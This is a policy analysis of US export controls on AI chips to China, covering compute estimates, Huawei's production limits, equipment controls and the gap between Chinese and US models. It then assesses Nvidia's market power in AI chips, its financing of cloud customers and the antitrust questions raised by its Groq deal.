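Cost is a weak objection to timing checks. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that developing the software would cost under $1 million and that a worldwide network of servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. At about $30,000 a chip, $12.5 million would buy roughly 400 H200s. Inspections and investigations of failed checks would add to the cost, and BIS has few people to do them.

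In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, also objected that the bill's tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says Nvidia representatives had told him in technical talks that of course they could do it. According to Newsroom America, they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked about it. The objection became much harder to defend once Nvidia started requiring its customers to use a location tool.

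Chips already sold are a more serious problem. The June text applies when a chip is exported, re-exported or transferred within a country, so it would do nothing about the hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents that smugglers have probably taken to China. Manufacturers could offer an update for older chips elsewhere, but a dishonest owner has no reason to install it. The problem should shrink as data centres replace their hardware, though chips too old for frontier training can still be useful for inference.

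Old designs may also be too easy to tamper with. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that the H100 probably isn't secure enough against someone reinstalling older firmware, the chip's built-in control software. New chips might therefore be necessary. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* argues that better physical protection for the secret key would make location checks much more trustworthy. But the June text doesn't direct the department to require any location mechanism that needs physical changes to hardware. That makes the first checks cheaper and quicker to introduce, but largely leaves Nvidia and its competitors to decide whether to build chips that can resist tampering by a determined smuggler.

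## Judging whether the chip controls work

Supporters expect the controls to leave Chinese developers with less compute, lengthen the American lead in AI and limit what the Chinese military can do with advanced chips. To judge any of these effects, an evaluator needs to know what would have happened without the controls, which nobody can observe.

Compute is the easiest to measure, but a company may have little of it because it lacks money rather than because the controls block its purchases. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the AI revenue of China's six leading AI companies at about 10% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined. A start-up with so little revenue could not have matched American spending even if Nvidia had been allowed to sell it any chip. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance have large profits from other businesses, so the controls probably hold them back more than they do the start-ups.

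The American lead also depends on algorithms, talent and copying. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that US agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, though analysts it quotes think efficiency also explains some of the progress. If the accusation is right, the lead could stay short however few chips China has, so a short lead doesn't show that the controls have failed. American developers were also ahead before the controls began in 2022, so a long lead wouldn't be evidence of success.

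Whether the controls work also depends on China's goals. Kyle Chan told a House committee that Chinese policymakers mainly want to use AI in factories, hospitals and government, and are not aiming for human-level general intelligence. An American lead of a few months at the frontier does little to prevent those uses.

There is very little public evidence about military use. C4ADS found that most of the institutions it traced buying restricted chips had ties to the Chinese government and defence industry. But it relied partly on government records, which are more likely to show state buyers than private ones. A tie to the defence industry also doesn't show how a buyer used the chips.

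### How much compute each side has

Epoch AI estimates from customs data that about 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The Chinese share includes chips made in China. The estimates are based on where chips are located, so they exclude compute that Chinese companies rent abroad.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds the rented chips. Its total is about 2.8 million H100-equivalents.

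| Source of China's compute | Best estimate (H100-equivalents) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.35 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Rented capacity | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

ChinaTalk compares this with a world total of 20 million H100-equivalents. If 72% of those are in the United States, American data centres hold about 14 million, five times what Chinese companies can use. The true ratio is a little different, because Chinese companies rent some of the American chips and American companies own chips elsewhere.

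The first three rows add up to 1.8 million, or 9% of the world total, close to Epoch AI's 10%. The two estimates aren't independent, because ChinaTalk took many of its chip counts from Epoch AI. With Epoch AI's higher median for smuggling, 660,000, China's total would be about 3 million.

Rented capacity is the largest source and the least certain. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents, so wide that its main conclusion is that nobody knows. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their compute serves Chinese companies, and none would say. In a second ChinaTalk article, a colleague estimated how much compute China's AI workloads need and also got 2.8 million. He says his method involves a lot of guesswork, so the match may be partly luck. The remote access rule of November 2026 now restricts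 this source, but these estimates were made too early to show any effect.

The delay in sending data abroad does not seem to prevent Chinese developers from using rented chips for large training runs, though ChinaTalk suspects it does. A training run needs fast links between the chips, but the engineers can be thousands of kilometres away. Chinese restrictions on sending data abroad are a more plausible obstacle.

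H100-equivalents also understate how well China can run finished models. Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million Nvidia H20s before April 2025. Those chips count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents, but they have the memory bandwidth of about 1.8 million H100s. The controls have therefore restricted Chinese training far more than Chinese inference.

### What limits Huawei's output

Huawei is China's leading AI chip designer, and SMIC makes most of its processors. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million of its Ascend AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Nvidia will produce about 5.9 million chips, which are much faster. In H100-equivalents, Huawei will produce 880,000 and Nvidia 23 million, so Huawei's output is less than 4% of Nvidia's.

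CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* also arrives at 4% for 2026, on the generous assumption that Huawei makes two million chips. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* gives Huawei's target for the year as up to 1.6 million dies, enough for only about 800,000 of the latest Ascends, which have two processor dies each. Either Huawei has done much better than it planned or Epoch AI's estimate is too high.

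SMIC can't buy the extreme ultraviolet machines that TSMC uses for its finest patterns. It has to use older deep ultraviolet machines and expose the same layer several times, which is slower and gives more chances for error. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process behind Nvidia's Rubin chips. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep this twofold advantage until 2030.

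**Yield.** Some of the dies on every disc, or wafer, have defects. If the defects are spread evenly, the share of good dies falls exponentially as the dies get larger:

yield = e^(−defects per mm² × die area in mm²)

Epoch AI illustrates this with a Huawei phone chip of 137 square millimetres and an assumed yield of 70%, which implies about 0.0026 defects per square millimetre. At that defect rate, about 18% of 665-square-millimetre dies, the size used in Huawei's 2025 flagship, would work. Huawei cut the dies in its new Ascend 950 to about 400 square millimetres, which would raise the yield to 35%.

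A wafer holds around 140 dies of that size. At a 35% yield, about 50 of them work, enough for 25 chips. Epoch AI's estimate includes about 1.07 million Ascend 950s, which would take roughly 3,600 wafers a month. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* puts SMIC's capacity at 7 nanometres and below at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, rising to 80,000 in 2027. Even if the real yield is half as high, SMIC can make many more processors than Huawei is using.

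Huawei's bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million Ascends will have Chinese-made HBM. Half will use a slower type of memory, and most of the rest will depend on foreign HBM that Chinese companies stockpiled or smuggled. Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of HBM in the last months of 2024, before US controls on it took effect. Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026.

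SemiAnalysis expects CXMT, China's largest memory maker, to increase the wafers it devotes to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 a month by the end of 2028. Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei used only Chinese HBM, Nvidia would have nearly 200 times Huawei's total computing output in 2026 and about 100 times by 2028. Over that period, Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM would shrink from about 73 times to 11 times, but its advantage in computing output per gigabyte would grow from 2.7 times to 9 times.

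Huawei would then be making about a million H100-equivalents a year, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI also considered a very optimistic case for 2030, in which China makes eighteen times as much HBM as at the end of 2026. In that case, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, still less than a fifth of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028.

The forecasts depend heavily on memory production that has barely started. Huawei does better on other measures. Its Ascend 950DT calculates half as fast as an H100 but reads its memory slightly faster. At likely prices, it also offers about as much memory bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's B300. For a Chinese company that mostly runs trained models, the gap is much smaller than in the headline figures.

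### Controls on chipmaking equipment

Most of the companies that make advanced chipmaking tools are in the United States, the Netherlands and Japan, so American controls alone would leave China with other suppliers. BIS began restricting these tools in October 2022, along with the chips, and added more tools and high-bandwidth memory in December 2024. The Dutch government has never let ASML ship an extreme ultraviolet machine to China, and since 2023 it has also required licences for the more advanced deep ultraviolet machines. Japan added 23 types of equipment to its control list in July 2023.

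The three systems don't match. Stacking memory requires etching tiny vertical channels through the silicon. Epoch AI notes that the American company Lam Research faces export controls on its tools for this step, while its Japanese competitor Tokyo Electron doesn't.

The tools that bond one die on top of another are mostly uncontrolled in all three countries. Huawei plans to use them to stack two layers of logic, which would fit more transistors into the same area without better lithography. Its first stacked Ascend chip is due in 2030. China's share of sales at Besi, a Dutch maker of bonding machines, rose from 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter. Not all of those machines are for Huawei, but governments that want to stop it from stacking chips are running out of time.

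Congress may soon force allies to match US controls. The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act would ban exports of DUV machines to all of China and tighten restrictions on five named Chinese chip companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. The Act also covers servicing, and it would give allies 150 days to adopt equivalent controls. After that, the United States would use the foreign direct product rule to apply its own controls to their companies.

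The sponsors argue in Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act* that Beijing uses front companies to get round restrictions on named firms, and that American toolmakers face stricter rules than their competitors. A countrywide ban would deal with the front companies. It would also cover memory factories, which use DUV machines too, so it could slow the HBM production that Huawei's growth depends on. The servicing ban may matter even more in the short term, because Chinese factories already own many foreign machines that need maintenance and spare parts.

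Dutch Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely ill-advised" and unnecessary, and his trade minister flew to Washington on 9 December to lobby against it. ABC News' *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban* (2026) cites an estimate from Morningstar, an investment research firm, that €5 billion to €7 billion of ASML's sales in China are at risk. That is 15% to 21% of ASML's 2025 revenue. Morningstar also says ASML could sell most of those machines elsewhere, which weakens the commercial objection. The objection that Washington would be setting Dutch export policy is harder to answer, and the controls have depended on Dutch cooperation from the start.

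The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 22 April. On 8 December, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that it might be postponed until 2027. But the defence bill text released that day includes it, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). Both chambers still had to vote.

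### How far Chinese models trail

Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023, according to Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one index. The gap has varied from 4 to 14 months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) ran its own tests and put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April.

The gap then seemed to close. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at building web interfaces, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). On a broader index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, Kimi K3 came third, behind those two models. Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmark results that Moonshot itself published, and Fable 5 on 12, by scaling01's count in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the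 US Frontier?* (2026).

Kimi K3 did much worse at cyberattack tasks, where UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly below the newest frontier models. Governments worry about these abilities, so this result probably matters more for judging the controls than the model's skill at web design.

Some analysts measure the gap in percentages. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, reported around 3%. A percentage gap can shrink just because the best models are close to full marks and have little room to improve, so it can be small while Chinese models are still many months behind.

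American companies have also released stronger models since the summer, including GPT-6 Astra in September. In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind, partly because of export controls and a crackdown on training on American models' answers. The evidence for late 2026 suggests a gap of roughly four to nine months, shorter for some coding tasks and longer for some cyber ones.

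Chinese developers have complained about chips for years. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a 2024 interview that the embargo on high-end chips was a problem for the company and that money never had been. DeepSeek later tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's chips. Epoch AI reports that Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek couldn't complete a training run and went back to Nvidia's chips.

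A Huawei executive was more optimistic, arguing in 2025 that Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the American restrictions, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Cunningham's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines that claim along with leaked remarks by Liang. Developers who want chips have a reason to exaggerate the shortage, and Huawei has a reason to play it down. DeepSeek's return to Nvidia is better evidence than either side's statements, because the company lost time and embarrassed an important supplier by switching back.

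### What economists have found

In 2020 Boston Consulting Group projected what would happen if the United States stopped all chip sales to China. It assumed that Chinese customers would switch to other suppliers, and calculated that American chip companies would lose 37% of their revenue and 18 percentage points of world market share. They would then have to cut research, and would lose more sales later as a result.

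The actual controls are much narrower, and the AI boom has more than replaced the lost sales. In the quarter to July 2025, Nvidia sold no H20s in China and its H20 revenue fell by $4 billion. Geopolitechs reports that Nvidia's data-centre compute revenue was $33.8 billion, 50% more than a year earlier. Nvidia's research spending has grown quickly too. As long as customers elsewhere are waiting for chips, a lost Chinese sale costs Nvidia little. If demand fell, the projection would become more relevant.

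In a 2024 staff report, *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, Matteo Crosignani and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York used supply-chain data to compare American suppliers whose Chinese customers had come under US export controls with other companies. Those suppliers' shares fell by about 2.5% more than expected, a total loss of some $130 billion. Their bank borrowing, profits and employment also fell. They stopped supplying some Chinese companies that the controls didn't cover, and they didn't find new customers elsewhere to replace them.

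This is good evidence that controls can be expensive for ordinary suppliers. It covers export blacklists in general, so it probably overstates the cost to AI chip companies, which have no trouble finding other customers. Share prices also reflect what investors expected, which may differ from what the companies eventually lost.

*Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling*, a 2024 article by Pengfei Han, Wei Jiang and Danqing Mei, used patents to measure how separately the two countries were developing each field of technology. As a field became more separate, Chinese companies in it took out more patents but became less productive and lost value. That fits what has happened in AI chips, where Chinese companies are inventing more and paying more for worse hardware. But this association doesn't establish that the separation caused the changes, because governments may target fields where Chinese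 companies were already investing heavily.

Market shares are the most direct measure of substitution. Chinese suppliers had 41% of China's AI server market in 2025, according to *China's homegrown silicon suppliers gain traction as Nvidia struggles*, from Tom's Hardware. Nvidia had 55%, down from the 95% it claims to have had in 2022. American controls explain only part of this shift, because Beijing has also restricted purchases of Nvidia's chips.

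### Delayed effects or faster self-sufficiency

Defenders of the controls argue that they work slowly. Chinese companies could buy chips nearly as good as the H100 until October 2023 and H20s until April 2025, and they stockpiled high-bandwidth memory before the controls on it took effect. Chips last for years, so China's shortage should get worse as the old ones wear out and American developers install newer generations.

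The hardware figures support this. CFR expects Huawei's output to fall from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2% in 2027, even with Huawei making five times as many chips. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's best chip, now about seven times as fast as Huawei's, will be 17.5 times as fast next year. Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2.

Model performance gives the defenders of the controls less support. After four years of controls, the best Chinese models are still about as far behind as they have been on average since 2023, and for part of 2026 they were closer. Ahmed's figure of nine months would fit the argument that the controls are slow to take effect, but earlier gaps have been longer and then closed. If the compute gap keeps widening through 2027 and the best Chinese models are still only half a year behind, that argument will be hard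 to maintain.

Critics reply that the controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency by sending customers to Huawei. David Sacks made a similar argument in defending the H200 sales. Epoch AI thinks feedback from those customers could substantially improve Huawei's software, which is years behind Nvidia's. Chinese-made chips already supply half the compute inside China, and Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that they now run popular models and are beginning to train them.

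Some of this would have happened anyway, because Beijing set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, eight years before the AI chip controls. The critics' argument also fails to distinguish restrictions on chip sales, which give Huawei more customers, from restrictions on equipment and memory, which limit how many chips it can make for them.

In 2026 Huawei can't get enough memory to supply its existing customers, so sending it more customers does little to raise its output, and selling more Nvidia chips to China would do equally little to reduce it. But if CXMT expands as planned, Huawei will increasingly be able to make more chips when demand rises. So the critics are probably wrong about the last few years but could be right by about 2028, unless the equipment controls slow CXMT down. The equipment controls therefore matter more in the long run than the rules on the chips themselves.

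### China's retaliation

China dominates the supply of several minerals that chipmakers and arms manufacturers need, and it has imposed its own controls on exporting them. In August 2023 it began requiring licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in specialised chips and optical equipment. In December 2024, a day after BIS announced its controls on HBM, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

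Rare earths gave China more leverage. These metals go into the strong magnets in cars, missiles and factory machinery, and China refines about 90% of the world's supply. In April 2025 it required export licences for seven of them in response to President Trump's tariffs. Within weeks some carmakers ran out of magnets and had to stop production.

In October 2025 Beijing went much further, announcing rules that borrowed from American law. Foreign companies would need a Chinese licence to export products in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the value, much as the foreign direct product rule covers chips made abroad with American technology. China would review licence applications connected with advanced chips case by case. The announcement came ten days after BIS introduced its 50% ownership rule.

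Both governments suspended their new rules for a year that November. Beijing had used rare earths to win a pause in an American export control, so retaliation can limit how strict the controls are as well as cause harm. The suspensions were due to end in November 2026, so companies that use Chinese rare earths need to know whether Beijing has extended its suspension.

The United States has leverage too. Epoch AI estimates that China's economy is 2.7 times as exposed as America's to a disruption in chip supplies. But mines and refineries outside China take years to build, as do chip factories in China, so each government can do the other a lot of damage in the meantime.

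## Assessing market power in AI chips

Nvidia's lead in AI chips could let it overcharge developers, favour some customers over others or keep rivals out. A competition authority that suspects this usually defines the market, measures shares, finds out what stops customers from switching, and then looks for harmful conduct. It can't skip the last step, because having a monopoly is lawful in both the EU and the United States unless the company abuses its position or builds it by unfair means.

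### Which chips compete with each other

To define a market, economists imagine one company selling every product in it. If that company could profitably raise its prices by 5%, the market is wide enough to analyse. If it would lose too many customers to some other product, that product belongs in the market too. The largest share of sales it can afford to lose is:

critical loss = price rise ÷ (price rise + margin)

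Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after paying to make the products, was 74.8% in the quarter to 25 October 2026, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). At that margin, a 5% price rise increases profit only if unit sales fall by less than about 6.3%.

The test misleads when prices are already too high. A monopolist raises its price until customers start to leave, so a further rise drives more away and makes it appear to face strong competition. American lawyers call this the cellophane fallacy, after a 1956 case in which the Supreme Court accepted that cellophane competed with other wrapping materials. Because the seller's margin is near 75%, an authority should give more weight to what customers have actually switched to.

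When the European Commission reviewed Nvidia's purchase of the software company Run:ai in 2024, it used a narrow market, GPUs for data centres, and concluded that Nvidia was probably dominant. That market leaves out Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium, which those companies make mainly for their own data centres. Whether these chips should be left out depends on the customer. An AI developer that rents compute can choose a TPU instead of an Nvidia chip, but a small cloud company that needs to own its chips has few alternatives to Nvidia besides AMD.

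### Shares and margins

In 2024 AMD sold a little over $5 billion of AI GPUs, while Nvidia sold about $100 billion of data-centre computing products, or about 95% of the two companies' combined sales. Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that Nvidia accounted for a little over 60% of the world's AI compute when in-house chips are included. European courts presume dominance above 50%, which Nvidia exceeds on both measures. American courts usually look for a share of around two-thirds or more, so whether the market includes in-house chips could decide a US case.

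| Stage | Leading suppliers | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Nvidia, with 60% to 95% depending on the market | 74.8% gross |
| Leading-edge fabrication | TSMC, with nearly all leading AI chips | About 60% gross (2025) |
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography | ASML, with the whole market | About 53% gross (2025) |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix about 60%, Micron and Samsung about 20% each (mid-2025) | SK Hynix: about 49% operating (2025) |

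Gross margin is calculated before research costs, so a company that spends heavily on new designs needs a high one. But research explains only a little of Nvidia's gross margin. In the quarter to July 2026, its operating expenses, which include research, were $8.4 billion on revenue of $96.2 billion, or less than 9%. Scarcity explains more, since customers were bidding for chips in short supply. *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), secwatch.observer's summary of Nvidia's filing, gives the company's gross margin forecast for the next quarter as 71% to 72%. That could be an early sign of competition, but higher memory prices would also reduce the margin.

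### What keeps buyers with Nvidia

Developers program Nvidia's GPUs through CUDA, a set of programming tools and ready-made routines that Nvidia has developed since 2006. Most researchers now write in PyTorch, a framework that can also run on AMD's chips and on TPUs, so they rarely write CUDA code directly. Switching chips is still difficult because engineers have tuned some routines by hand for speed on Nvidia's chips, and because some faults appear only when thousands of chips work together. Nvidia's licence also forbids users from reverse-engineering its tools' output to translate it for other companies' chips.

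Most of the cost of switching is therefore fixed. If moving off CUDA takes $20 million of engineers' time and the new chips are 20% cheaper, switching saves money only for a developer that would otherwise spend more than $100 million on Nvidia chips. If AI coding agents cut the engineering cost to $5 million, the break-even point falls to $25 million. CUDA should therefore protect Nvidia less each year, and Nvidia's smaller customers should be the last to benefit.

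**Networking.** Nvidia bought the Israeli networking company Mellanox in 2020 for about $7 billion, and sells the switches and cables that connect its chips. Nvidia's current flagship product is a rack of 72 GPUs with fast links between them. A buyer that wants AMD's processors can't put them in that rack, so it has to replace the processors, links and switches together. Google avoided this problem by designing its own network for the TPU. AMD planned its first comparable rack for the second half of 2026.

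**Advance purchases.** Nvidia's commitments to buy supplies rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in a single quarter, according to secwatch.observer. Its manufacturing costs that quarter were about $29 billion, so the commitments would cover more than three years of production at that rate, though Nvidia is growing fast and will presumably use them sooner. These orders help suppliers finance new factories, but they may also tie up the packaging lines and memory that a rival with a better chip would need.

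The largest developers have found alternatives to Nvidia's chips. Google trains its Gemini models on its own TPUs. In October 2025 Anthropic agreed to use up to a million TPUs, and it also trains on Amazon's Trainium. The same month, OpenAI agreed to install 6 gigawatts of AMD's chips over several years, and in return AMD gave OpenAI the right to acquire up to about a tenth of AMD. AMD's willingness to give so much for a large customer suggests that Nvidia's position is strong.

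In-house chips have taken some growth from Nvidia but have not yet forced down its margin. Nvidia sold $60.1 billion of data-centre products to hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, in the October 2026 quarter. Its published growth rates imply an increase of about 71% in a year. Its sales to other data-centre customers rose 195%. Companies with their own chips are thus buying more from Nvidia, but their purchases are growing much more slowly than those of companies without them.

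### What the FTC panel warned about

In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) held a public discussion on chips and cloud computing. Its staff published the main remarks in a quote book, *Tech Summit on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The four panellists included a former chip founder, Dave Rauchwerk, and a consultant on cloud costs, Corey Quinn. The FTC warns that the panellists were not a representative sample, and most of their remarks were opinions. Nearly three years later, the remarks can be checked.

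Quinn's main complaint was that "all roads lead to Nvidia". In the quarter that ended three days after the panel, Nvidia had data-centre revenue of $18.4 billion and a gross margin of 76%. By October 2026 that revenue had risen nearly sixfold, to a reported $107.6 billion, and the margin was only about a percentage point lower. The bottleneck Quinn described remains. Quinn also feared that suppliers would add "a zero or two" to their prices, which has not happened. Each generation of chips does more computation per dollar, although a competitive market would probably have passed more of the saving on to buyers.

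Rauchwerk worried about the prospects of new chip companies. He said about 5,000 venture capitalists were investing in AI start-ups but only 300 in semiconductor start-ups, because the biggest potential customers were designing their own chips. His prediction has proved only partly right. Cerebras, a start-up that makes AI processors, signed a contract with OpenAI in January 2026 worth more than $10 billion, but another start-up, Groq, licensed its technology to Nvidia. The hyperscalers' chips, which Rauchwerk saw as a barrier to competition, have become Nvidia's main competition. They give developers an alternative to Nvidia but don't help chip start-ups find customers.

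He also warned, without giving an example, that a hyperscaler could read its chips' memory to see what customers were running, and then copy it. Nvidia has since added encryption that can hide a customer's work from the cloud company, though the customer has to turn it on. A newer version of his worry concerns Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software, which collects data from foreign neoclouds. Nvidia learns a good deal about its customers' businesses from that data.

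Quinn said on the panel that access to scarce chips came down to "who can genuflect the hardest to the feudal lord", and asked for more transparency. No authority has since required Nvidia to publish how it allocates chips, but the US Justice Department is investigating whether the company pressured buyers.

Ganesh Sitaraman, who directs a policy institute at Vanderbilt University, pointed out that one company led in designing advanced chips, one led in making them, and only one made the lithography machines used to produce them. All three companies still hold those positions. TSMC started making Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Arizona in October 2025, which reduces the danger from an earthquake or a war in Taiwan, but customers still depend on TSMC.

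Sitaraman's other concern was that governments might hesitate to act against companies they rely on, as they did with banks after the financial crisis. This concern looks stronger now because, since the panel, the US government has arranged to collect a share of the revenue from Nvidia's sales to China, so it gains when those sales rise. That doesn't prove that anyone has been lenient with Nvidia, but an enforcement agency would prefer its own government to have no financial interest in the company's sales.

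Later government statements make many of the same points. In July 2024 the heads of four agencies, the European Commission, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, the US Justice Department and the US Federal Trade Commission, signed the *Joint statement on competition in generative AI foundation models and AI products* (2024). Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, lists the main risks they identified: a few firms controlling key inputs, powerful firms extending their position into AI, and deals between large players that neutralise a competitor. The agencies favoured fair dealing, interoperability and choice.

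The statement created no new powers, and three of its four signatories had left office by early 2025. Its third risk has proved the most relevant, since it describes the kind of deal that Nvidia later made with Groq. The OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, took up competition in AI infrastructure in 2025. Authorities from the G7 countries met in Paris on 4 December 2026 for a summit on key inputs into AI, according to the Autorité de la concurrence's *G7 French Presidency hosts Competition Summit regarding key inputs into Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

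### The 2026 memory shortage

The panel hardly mentioned memory, which became the next bottleneck. A gigabyte of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) takes up roughly three times as much factory capacity as a gigabyte of ordinary memory. When SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron moved production to HBM, they had less capacity left for phone and PC memory. Contract prices for ordinary memory rose by more than half in the first three months of 2026.

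Large AI buyers got memory before people buying PC parts and small manufacturers without long-term contracts. SK Hynix had found buyers for all its 2026 output by October 2025. In December 2025 Micron announced that it would close Crucial, its consumer brand, to improve supply to its larger customers.

Sellers normally serve the highest bidder first in a shortage, and this is not evidence of abuse. The memory makers' history would give an authority a better reason to look closely. Samsung and Hynix (now SK Hynix) pleaded guilty in the United States in 2005 to fixing memory prices, and Micron avoided charges by cooperating. But three companies can all raise prices in a shortage without talking to each other, so investigators would need evidence of contact.

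A chip start-up can't outbid Nvidia for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) or commit to buying it years ahead. It can avoid needing HBM by designing a processor that keeps all its data on the chip itself, as Groq does. Groq, from which Nvidia took a licence, was thus one of the few rivals that the memory shortage could not hold back.

### Nvidia's support for its own customers

Nvidia helps many of its customers pay for its chips. It buys shares in some of them, guarantees others' debts and promises to rent back capacity they can't sell. The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* describes the company as "something of a central bank" for smaller cloud companies. Nvidia has also agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion to help OpenAI lease computing infrastructure.

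Nvidia's high gross margin makes it unusually able to guarantee customers' chip purchases. It keeps about $750 million of every $1 billion in sales after manufacturing costs. If a customer could not otherwise have bought the chips, Nvidia could guarantee the full $1 billion and still cover those costs as long as it paid out no more than three-quarters of that amount. AMD's gross margin is around 50%, so it could afford to lose only about half. A rival therefore has to match the credit support Nvidia can offer as well as the quality of its chips.

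The guarantees also make demand harder to judge. When Nvidia invests in a company that spends the money on Nvidia chips, Nvidia records the sale as revenue even if nobody yet wants to rent those chips. This is mainly a problem for investors, but competition suffers if the money comes with conditions, such as requiring customers to avoid AMD or take Nvidia's advice on whom to serve.

There is some evidence of the second. In July 2026 Nvidia introduced a programme that gave small cloud companies credit support in return for a share of their revenue. The American Bazaar's *Nvidia pauses AI cloud financing deals amid control, antitrust concerns* (2026), citing Reuters and The Wall Street Journal, reports that Nvidia told some of them to rent only to customers it had approved, and that it preferred them to serve several small AI firms rather than one large one. Some cloud companies objected, and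 Nvidia employees worried about antitrust scrutiny and the control this gave the company. Within two months Nvidia had paused some of the deals.

The company replied that its new business model "opens up compute access" and was still in place. The claim about access has some merit, because banks are reluctant to lend billions to a young cloud company without a guarantee, and without such companies the hyperscalers would have even less competition. Nvidia's sales figures also support the claim, as customers other than hyperscalers made up about 44% of its data-centre revenue in the October 2026 quarter, up from roughly 31% a year earlier.

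Nearly all the new cloud companies rent out Nvidia's chips. Nvidia's financing of these companies makes cloud computing more competitive but, if anything, makes the chip market less competitive. A competition authority could keep most of the benefit to cloud competition by allowing Nvidia's loans and guarantees but banning conditions on whose chips a cloud company buys and which customers it serves.

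### Takeovers and the Groq deal

Authorities have had more success challenging Nvidia's takeovers than its everyday conduct. In 2020, Nvidia offered $40 billion for Arm, a British company whose processor designs many of Nvidia's competitors license. Regulators feared that Nvidia would withhold new designs from those competitors or learn about their plans. The FTC sued to block the deal in December 2021, British and European authorities opened detailed reviews, and Nvidia abandoned the deal in February 2022.

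Run:ai, whose software shares out work among GPUs, was a much smaller purchase, at a reported $700 million. The deal was too small to trigger an automatic European review, but the Commission reviewed it at Italy's request. It approved the deal without conditions in December 2024 because customers could still use other companies' software with Nvidia's GPUs.

In December 2025, instead of buying Groq, Nvidia took a non-exclusive licence to its technology and hired several of its executives, including the founder, Jonathan Ross. Stanciuc (2026), in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*, writes that the department has sent Nvidia a formal request for information. Kitson (2026), in *US investigates Nvidia deal with Groq over possible antitrust violation*, puts the deal's price at $17 billion, while other accounts give $20 billion.

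Nvidia argues that Groq still exists, can license its technology to others and had no right to stop its engineers from leaving. Stanciuc thinks the department may struggle to prove its case, because a non-exclusive licence doesn't transfer control. The price is the best argument against Nvidia. It was more than twice the $6.9 billion at which investors had valued the whole of Groq three months earlier. Few companies would pay that much for a licence that any competitor could also buy, so Nvidia was presumably paying to get Groq's people or to weaken Groq as a competitor.

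American merger rules require agencies to disregard the form of a deal if its purpose was to avoid notification. But at the 2025 rate of about $53,000 a day, the fine for a full year's violation would be only about $19 million, roughly 0.1% of the lower price. Stanciuc reports that the department is unlikely to force Nvidia to undo the deal. If that is right, a company with enough money can avoid a review by paying a comparatively small fine.

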